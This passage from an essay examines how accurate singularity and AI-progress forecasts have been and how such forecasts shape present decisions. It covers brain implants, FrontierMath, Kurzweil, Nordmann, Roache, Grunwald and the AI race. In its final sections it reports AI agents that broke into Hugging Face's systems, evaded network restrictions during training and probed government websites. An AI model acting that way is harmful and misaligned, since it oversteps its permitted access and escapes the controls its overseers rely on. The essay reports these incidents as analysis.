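The date doesn't follow from those two figures. A twentyfold rise in four years means a doubling every 11 months, and at that rate the speed would have gone from five letters a minute to that of speech, 750 letters or about 150 words a minute, by around 2013. A straight line through the same points reaches only 22 letters a minute in 2020. To match speech in 2020, the speed would have had to double about every 23 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. The forecaster may have borrowed the rate from computer chips, which is the habit Nordmann was complaining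 about.

The next table shows the results, counting five characters as a word. The early figures come from Stanford's *New brain implant turns visualized letters into text* and Williams's *Brain-Computer Interface (BCI)* in *The Scientist*. Teams at Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and the University of California, Davis, published the speech results in medical and scientific journals. The 2026 result comes from the technology site Live in the Future.

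| Reported | What the person does | Words a minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Not stated by Nordmann | 1 | – |
| Before 2021 | Imagines moving a cursor over a keyboard | 8 | – |
| 2021 | Imagines handwriting | 18 | 6% of characters |
| 2023, Stanford | Tries to speak | 62 | 24% of words |
| 2023, UCSF | Tries to speak | 78 | 25% of words |
| 2024, UC Davis | Tries to speak | 32 | 2.5% of words |
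| 2026 | Imagines typing | 22 | 1.6% of words |

Mind Matters (2021) quotes a researcher who puts ordinary speech at 150 to 200 words a minute. In 2021 the fastest implant worked at about a tenth of that speed, so Nordmann was right about the date. The forecast failed even by Kurzweil's rule, under which a prediction is "essentially correct" if it comes true a couple of years late. The best systems of 2023 were half as fast as speech and got a quarter of the words wrong. More accurate systems since then have been slower.

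Nordmann's explanation has held up less well. He called the great concentration needed to send each bit the "critical limit" on speed. His description fit devices on which people picked out letters one by one. The implants of 2023 reached much higher speeds because their users tried to talk instead of spelling out messages, though this can still be tiring for someone with paralysis.

He also said that engineers would have to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. The teams did not have to work out how the brain represents a thought, though they did rely on years of research into how the areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw behave during speech. Surgeons placed the electrodes over those areas. The teams then recorded brain activity while a volunteer attempted thousands of known sentences, trained a neural network to match the activity to speech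 sounds, and used a language model to choose the most likely words. In 2021, one of the researchers behind the handwriting implant said that scientists did not fully understand how the brain produces speech, but two years later his team was decoding speech from brain activity.

Nordmann could reply that these are still what he called brain-machine interfaces, which pick up signals for movement, and that he demanded more knowledge only for a "mind-machine interface" that reads thoughts. He would be right on a strict reading, but few readers of his essay in 2008 would have expected a paralyzed woman to produce 78 words a minute by 2023. If Kurzweil gets no benefit of the doubt for ambiguous wording, Nordmann shouldn't either.

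He has been entirely right about the social side of the forecast. He cites a 2002 American government report that predicted direct links between brains and computers would replace spoken language when speed was a priority. The implants help people who can't speak, but they require brain surgery and are slower than speech, so almost nobody who can talk would choose one.

### Skeptics of AI

Armstrong and colleagues also graded Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off, and that computers would have trouble with the ambiguity of ordinary language. He was right about all three for decades, and largely for the right reasons. But he was wrong to infer from these difficulties that digital computers might be near their limit and that researchers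 could do nothing directly toward building intelligent machines with them. Language models, which run on digital computers, now handle most everyday ambiguity well.

In 1965 there was little reason to trust Hubert Dreyfus over the specialists. Four of the best-qualified people in the world had written the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They expected ten researchers to make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. Their plan was careful and their record excellent, but the problems took decades. Armstrong and colleagues admit that, by any reasonable standard at the time, people should have believed the Dartmouth group.

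Recent skeptics have more often argued that AI improves slowly relative to the resources put into it. Thorstad, for example, cited evidence that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. Results on FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, look like a counterexample. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before.

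The two scores come from slightly different tests. Tier 4 began with 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI replaced it with a corrected set of 43. Wrong answer keys could have lowered the first score. But even if errors had made it impossible to score on 42 percent of the original problems, the best system would have solved only about 9 percent of the others.

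The rise from 5 to 97.6 percent was fast, but it doesn't show that progress accelerated. A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so steady improvement looks like an S-curve. If the odds of solving a typical problem grew by the same factor every month, about 1.6, the score would rise from 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months. The other figures in this table are calculated from that assumption and are not test results.

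| Months from July 2025 | −7 | −3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 22% | 59% | 89% | 98% |

The same steady process produced a score that stayed near zero for seven months and then seemed to explode over the next seven. Someone watching only the first seven months might have concluded that AI could not do this kind of mathematics. Thorstad's point about cost also still holds, because AI companies were spending much more on computing by the end of the period.

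The FrontierMath results are evidence against the view that AI would make little progress on hard problems. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao said of some of the benchmark's original problems that they would probably resist AI for at least several years. Epoch AI later added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, which lasted 14 months.

Professional forecasters made similar mistakes. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median "superforecaster" (a person with an outstanding record of predictions) said 2035. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert in its newer surveys was still substantially underestimating progress.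 Most of these people were not critics of singularity forecasts, but anyone who used expert opinion to dismiss rapid progress in AI was relying on forecasts that underestimated it.

A singularity forecast still needs much more evidence than rapid progress on a benchmark. Once a system has solved all 43 problems, the test can't show whether it is still improving, let alone whether each improvement makes the next one faster. Tier 4 also measures only how well a system answers questions that mathematicians have already posed. It doesn't measure how well the system chooses worthwhile questions or how quickly a discovery would change medicine or industry.

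### Quantities and consequences

Kurzweil's best predictions mostly extended curves that engineers had been measuring for years. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, he expected a computer to defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Chess programs' ratings had been rising steadily for decades. The supercomputer he predicted arrived three years late. Armstrong and colleagues also credit most of his success to his model, continued exponential growth in computing, and advise readers to trust the model more than his personal judgment.

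Kurzweil did worse when he predicted how growth in computing would change society. He expected that by 2009 software would do the teaching while teachers focused mainly on students' motivation and well-being. The New Atlantis cites another example from a review by Alex Knapp of *Forbes*, who found most of the predictions wrong. Kurzweil had written that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion. Computers kept improving, but in 2009 the United States was in a recession that had begun with mortgages and banks and was its worst since the 1930s.

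A forecast of a quantity can also fail badly. In 2001 Kurzweil said that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year within ten years. Luu points out that the true figures were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than he first forecast. The 1960 population formula and Modis's ceiling for internet use also concerned countable quantities. In the successful cases, the quantity had grown at a fairly steady rate for a long time, and Kurzweil extended that rate. With life expectancy, he started from an inflated rate and assumed that it would rise. Adams had no measure of human thought, so the most we can say about his first date is that thought does not seem to have reached its limit in 1921.

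*AI 2027* shows the opposite pattern. Progress has been slower than its quantitative predictions but has roughly matched its qualitative ones. The qualitative predictions may have held up because its authors understood the industry well. However, a prediction like "AI agents are impressive but unreliable" also leaves more room for interpretation than a score of 85 percent, and the authors were judging their own predictions.

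Forecasts of consequences probably do worse than forecasts of quantities, since people have to adopt a technology and reorganize their work before it changes much. The record is too thin to show how much worse. Nobody sorted Kurzweil's statements into quantities and consequences before grading them, and it is easy to find a pattern afterward. A commenter who had graded some of the predictions saw a different pattern, in which Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware and biology but did much better on software.

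Armstrong's data would allow a rough test of whether predicted quantities come true more often than predicted consequences. Suppose someone who had not seen the grades sorted the 105 statements about 2019 into these two groups, the groups were about equal in size, and 40 percent of the quantities but only 20 percent of the consequences had come true. If the statements were independent, that difference would be a little over twice its standard error, enough to suggest a real effect. The evidence would be weaker than that because one mistaken expectation about virtual reality made several statements false, and a single forecaster made all 105.

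## What do singularity forecasts do in the present?

A forecast can change what people do long before anyone can check whether it was right. Companies invest in technologies they expect to succeed, and students choose careers in fields they expect to grow. Because a forecast of a singularity in 2045 can do good or harm today whether or not it comes true, some philosophers of technology judge such forecasts by their effects as well as their accuracy.

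### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized speculative ethics, which is moral debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were already on the way. He was writing mainly about human enhancement, the use of technology to give healthy people new or greater abilities, but he was also thinking of Kurzweil's curves.

Nordmann gives the example of research on aging. The argument begins with a harmless conditional: if people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether refusing someone the treatment amounted to murder. Someone can accept this and still think the treatment impossible. But people then drop the "if" and discuss the treatment as something that will arrive, so anyone who questions the research seems to be abandoning patients it could save. The argument concludes that everyone has a duty to support the research now, although nobody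 has shown that it can work. Nordmann takes this further than the longevity researcher he quotes, Aubrey de Grey, who said only that he saw no difference between preventing a death with medicine and preventing it by defeating aging.

Forecasters who extend a curve usually add "if present trends continue", but the curve makes this condition easier to ignore, because readers who know how long Moore's law lasted tend to assume that the trends will continue. Nordmann found this assumption in the forecast that brain-computer interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. He also complained that academic historians of technology had ignored such curves instead of rebutting them in public.

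Nordmann also criticized Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that, by this reasoning, anything we can't rule out deserves serious attention. He was right that not knowing when something will happen doesn't make any particular date likely. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, and in 2026 that looks like better advice than dismissing it as incredible.

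Nordmann's main worry is that time spent on imaginary machines that read thoughts leaves less for real ones that act on the brain, because he regards ethical concern as a scarce resource. Surgeons were already treating tremors and severe depression with implanted electrodes that altered patients' movements and moods, and he thought this deserved more of ethicists' time.

He doesn't object to every warning based on a trend. He says people worried about global warming first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. Some governments have since begun to plan for the consequences too. In 2023, Australia agreed to admit up to 280 people a year from Tuvalu, an island country threatened by rising seas. Thinking about consequences early can be prudent if someone has checked the trend.

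One of the examples Nordmann gave in 2007 has become less remote. He listed proposals to change criminal law so that courts could hold intelligent machines responsible for their actions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI, not its agents. People had rightly expected machines to do such things, but officials were still asking the old question of who was in charge of them.

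### Roache's reply

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that ethicists should work on whatever matters most, which depends on how much is at stake as well as how likely the outcome is. In her view, even a very unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. She also warned that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would have to make their choices without ethical guidance.

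We can calculate the expected benefit of early work by multiplying the chance of an outcome by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm the work could prevent. Suppose a present problem is certain to do 100 units of harm, and work on it can prevent 5 percent, or 5 units. The table shows what the same amount of work would achieve on a remote problem that would do 10,000 units of harm.

| Chance of the remote outcome | 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
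|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented if early work removes 5 percent | 0.05 | 5 | 50 |
| Harm prevented if early work removes 0.5 percent | 0.005 | 0.5 | 5 |

In the first row, work on the remote problem is worth between a hundredth and ten times as much as work on the present one. Roache's rule is sound, but to use it we have to know roughly which column we are in, and often nobody knows that for a technology that depends on future discoveries. The second row shows another difficulty, which is that early work may achieve little if nobody knows what the technology will look like.

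The rule also fails when the stakes are unlimited, because then even the smallest chance outweighs everything else. Fisher and Severini mention the extreme case of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who did not help create it. Commentators have compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. To avoid such conclusions, anyone who uses Roache's rule has to disregard possibilities not supported by evidence, which brings them closer to Nordmann's position.

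Roache and Nordmann still disagree about where to begin. Roache would compare possible futures by their value. Nordmann thinks our values are tied to our present circumstances, so they are a poor measure of a world of very different people. He would replace the question of what the future will bring with "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" That means asking how credible the promise is and whether it solves a problem people already recognize.

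AI has narrowed this disagreement. Nordmann suggests that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that someone is already funding research based on it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By this test, AI systems that improve AI are now a proper subject for ethics.

Not all speculation involves a forecast. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, separates speculative ethics, the study of "what if?" questions, from anticipatory ethics, which also involves trying to establish what is plausible. Rueda once imagined a cheap, safe pill that made people far more moral, and argued that organizing its use against climate change would still be very hard. That argument works even if no such pill is possible. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can prompt questions people would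 otherwise miss. Nordmann also accepts thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes them for foresight. Anyone who forecasts a singularity by a particular date is claiming foresight, and so needs evidence that Rueda's thought experiment does not require.

### Grunwald on visions of the future

Armin Grunwald is a German physicist and philosopher who works in technology assessment, a field that advises parliaments and the public about the consequences of new technologies. In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, he argues that it would be a mistake to ignore speculative visions, because they can have large effects even if the technology they envision never works.

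In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a machine that would build any object atom by atom. Nobody has built one, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could. Yet according to Grunwald, the idea helped nanotechnology attract public money, and the American government's program used the phrase "Shaping the World Atom by Atom". He also cites a nuclear reactor at Kalkar in Germany, which cost about seven billion marks and was supposed to help provide almost unlimited energy. Builders finished it, but public support for nuclear power had collapsed, and the reactor never produced electricity. The vision of almost unlimited energy still affected government spending and helped the antinuclear movement grow.

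Grunwald uses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a "future present", which is what will exist at some later date, and a "present future", which is someone's current picture of that date. Nobody can observe a future present yet, but we can study a present future for the knowledge, values and assumptions that went into it. The table applies some of Grunwald's categories to Kurzweil's forecast.

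| Ingredient | Example in Kurzweil's forecast |
|---|---|
| Established knowledge | Computing became far cheaper during the twentieth century |
| Estimates that draw on knowledge | Its price-performance can still improve by a factor of trillions |
| Other things staying equal | Companies will keep paying for better chips |
| Values | Greater intelligence and longer lives are worth having |
| Utopian ideas | Intelligence will spread until it saturates the universe |

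Two people can agree on the first row and disagree about the rest. Sorting a forecast this way prevents readers from treating the data on computing as evidence for the last two rows.

Grunwald would also ask who made a forecast, and for what purpose. *A Brief History of a Short Hype* cites the historian Patrick McCray, who found that Drexler and Kurzweil, unlike most futurists and science-fiction writers, worked on the technologies they promoted. This work gave them a reason to exaggerate, but it may also have given them knowledge their critics lacked.

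Knud Böhle, who works at the same institute as Grunwald, objected to this turn toward interpretation in *Desorientierung der TA oder Orientierungsgewinn?* (2015). He disputes the inference that if we have no reliable knowledge of a technology's consequences, we can only interpret the stories people tell about it. He wants technology assessment to stay involved in practical decisions. Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, describe their approach as correcting and extending the older kind of assessment, which leaves room for both kinds.

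Grunwald is right that a forecast can be useful because it doesn't come true. He cites Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned that pesticides such as DDT could leave a world without birds. The book helped persuade governments to restrict DDT, and many bird populations recovered, so it would be a mistake to count Carson's warning as a failed prediction. But Grunwald goes too far when he writes that extrapolating a trend gives no knowledge of what will happen. Farmer and Lafond's test on past costs showed that it can.

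### Helplessness and who decides

Critics of technological determinism worry that singularity forecasts, unlike Rachel Carson's warnings about pesticides, which readers could act on, convince people that nothing they do will matter. Edgerton calls such hype "a political intervention" that makes people feel helpless and out of date. The reasoning is that if everything is about to change, what we know about the past no longer counts and there is no time to argue. He adds that the politicians who talk most about unprecedented change often promise policies that would change nothing.

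The political theorist Langdon Winner spent much of his career asking who makes the decisions that other people later experience as technological progress. One of his cases is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California began to develop in the late 1940s. The machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of the decade some 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner attributed this to a series of reasonable-looking choices by a public university and the largest growers, not to a plot against small farmers and farm workers. The people who lost their farms and jobs had no say in those choices.

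A chart of tons harvested per hour would show steady progress through all of this. In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, the Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2025) similarly describes the development of AI as successive waves of human choices. He thinks the humanities should help people see those choices and ask who gets to make them.

But Winner's case doesn't show that a forecast made anyone passive. Farm workers lost out because they lacked power, and they would have lacked it even if nobody had called the machine inevitable. To test Edgerton's claim, we need to look at what people do when they believe change is accelerating.

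### Belief and the race

Fisher and Severini argue that believing artificial general intelligence is coming makes some people very active. A company or government that expects it will want to build it first. They write that if such AI ever does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Suppose, for example, that a company must spend $1 billion for an even chance of beating its one rival, and the winner earns $10 billion if the technology works. On average, the company profits only if the chance that the technology works is above 20 percent. If both companies put that chance at 10 percent, neither invests. If a forecast raises their estimate to 30 percent, both invest, and their spending makes an early success more likely.

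Shared expectations can't make an impossible machine work. They helped chipmakers keep to a schedule, but they couldn't get processors to 10 gigahertz. So Fisher and Severini's argument applies to when a technology arrives, and to technologies that people could build if they spent enough.

Belief in a singularity can also affect the evidence for it. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied instead on surveys in which AI experts estimated when machines would reach human level. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts got their expectations from the singularity movement. Only 31 percent of the people approached for the more recent survey replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

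In the survey, respondents from a conference on artificial general intelligence gave 2040 as their median date for an even chance of human-level AI, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. The choice of respondents may therefore have moved the date by about ten years. However, only 29 of the most-cited researchers replied, and they may have absorbed the same ideas as the conference respondents.

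### The comparison with prophecy

Kurzweil's critics often call his forecast religious, and Fisher and Severini give several reasons why. Kurzweil has described the singularity as humanity's destiny, and when a documentary maker asked him whether God existed, he answered "Not yet." The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn has found strong similarities between his ideas and those of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought that evolution was moving toward a final union of minds.

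The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked in "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" (2012) whether the hope of surviving death as software belongs to science. Comparing such forecasts with religion helps explain why they appeal to people and why they include immortality, which doesn't follow from any curve of computing power. The comparison may also explain why some believers remain confident after predicted dates pass. It explains much less about people who expect rapid progress in AI but don't promise immortality.

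The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed around 1930 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", and some physicists suspected him of bringing the biblical creation into physics. In the 1960s astronomers found radiation left over from that early period, which was evidence for the expansion whether or not his faith had influenced him. Skeptics of the singularity can also have motives, such as wanting to believe that human intelligence is unique.

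Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued more carefully in "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" (2012). Fideism is belief that rests on faith instead of argument or evidence. They compared the grounds for expecting an intelligence explosion with the grounds philosophers have offered for believing in miracles. They concluded that nobody had good reason to expect the singularity, because believers had neither a sound deductive argument nor good empirical evidence, but they did not rule it out.

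This is a claim about evidence, so new evidence can weaken it. Measurements such as METR's time horizon now give an empirical reason to expect rapid progress in AI, though not yet an explosion. Some forecasters also behave unlike prophets. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted within a year that *AI 2027* had overestimated the pace of progress.

### Calls for a slowdown

Some of the people who believed forecasts of accelerating change most strongly have tried to resist it, which does not fit the claim that such forecasts make people passive. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called for scientists to give up some lines of research, after conversations with Kurzweil convinced him that dangerous machines were closer than he had thought. Fisher and Severini describe a later case, in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives warned in May 2023 that AI could cause human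 extinction. Within two weeks, the UN secretary-general cited the warning in support of proposals for governing AI.

In 2026 the calls came from people building the technology as well as from outsiders. "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, called for slower development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these.

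Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Fisher and Severini report that in 2021 he had described the technological future as "unstoppable". He and Amodei now spoke of rapid progress as something that would happen unless people intervened. Edgerton objects to the belief that such progress will happen whatever people do, so his objection doesn't apply to someone who extrapolates a trend in order to argue for changing it.

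Companies have found it harder to act on the belief. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. In September it released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. This fits the race that Fisher and Severini describe, in which a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down but not want to do so alone.

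Some companies did stop work for a while, but mainly because of things that had already happened. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to an agent that had evaded network restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Nordmann could fairly say that present problems slowed the work more than any forecast had. A defender of forecasting could reply that the companies recognized the danger quickly because people had been warning about it for years, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which of them is right.

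The events of that month further support Edgerton's complaint that there is no time to argue, and give more reason to ask Winner's question about who decides. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It had no legal force, and Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI. On 5 October the New York City Council questioned AI companies and their former employees about the risks, but a city council has little power over how fast those companies train their models.
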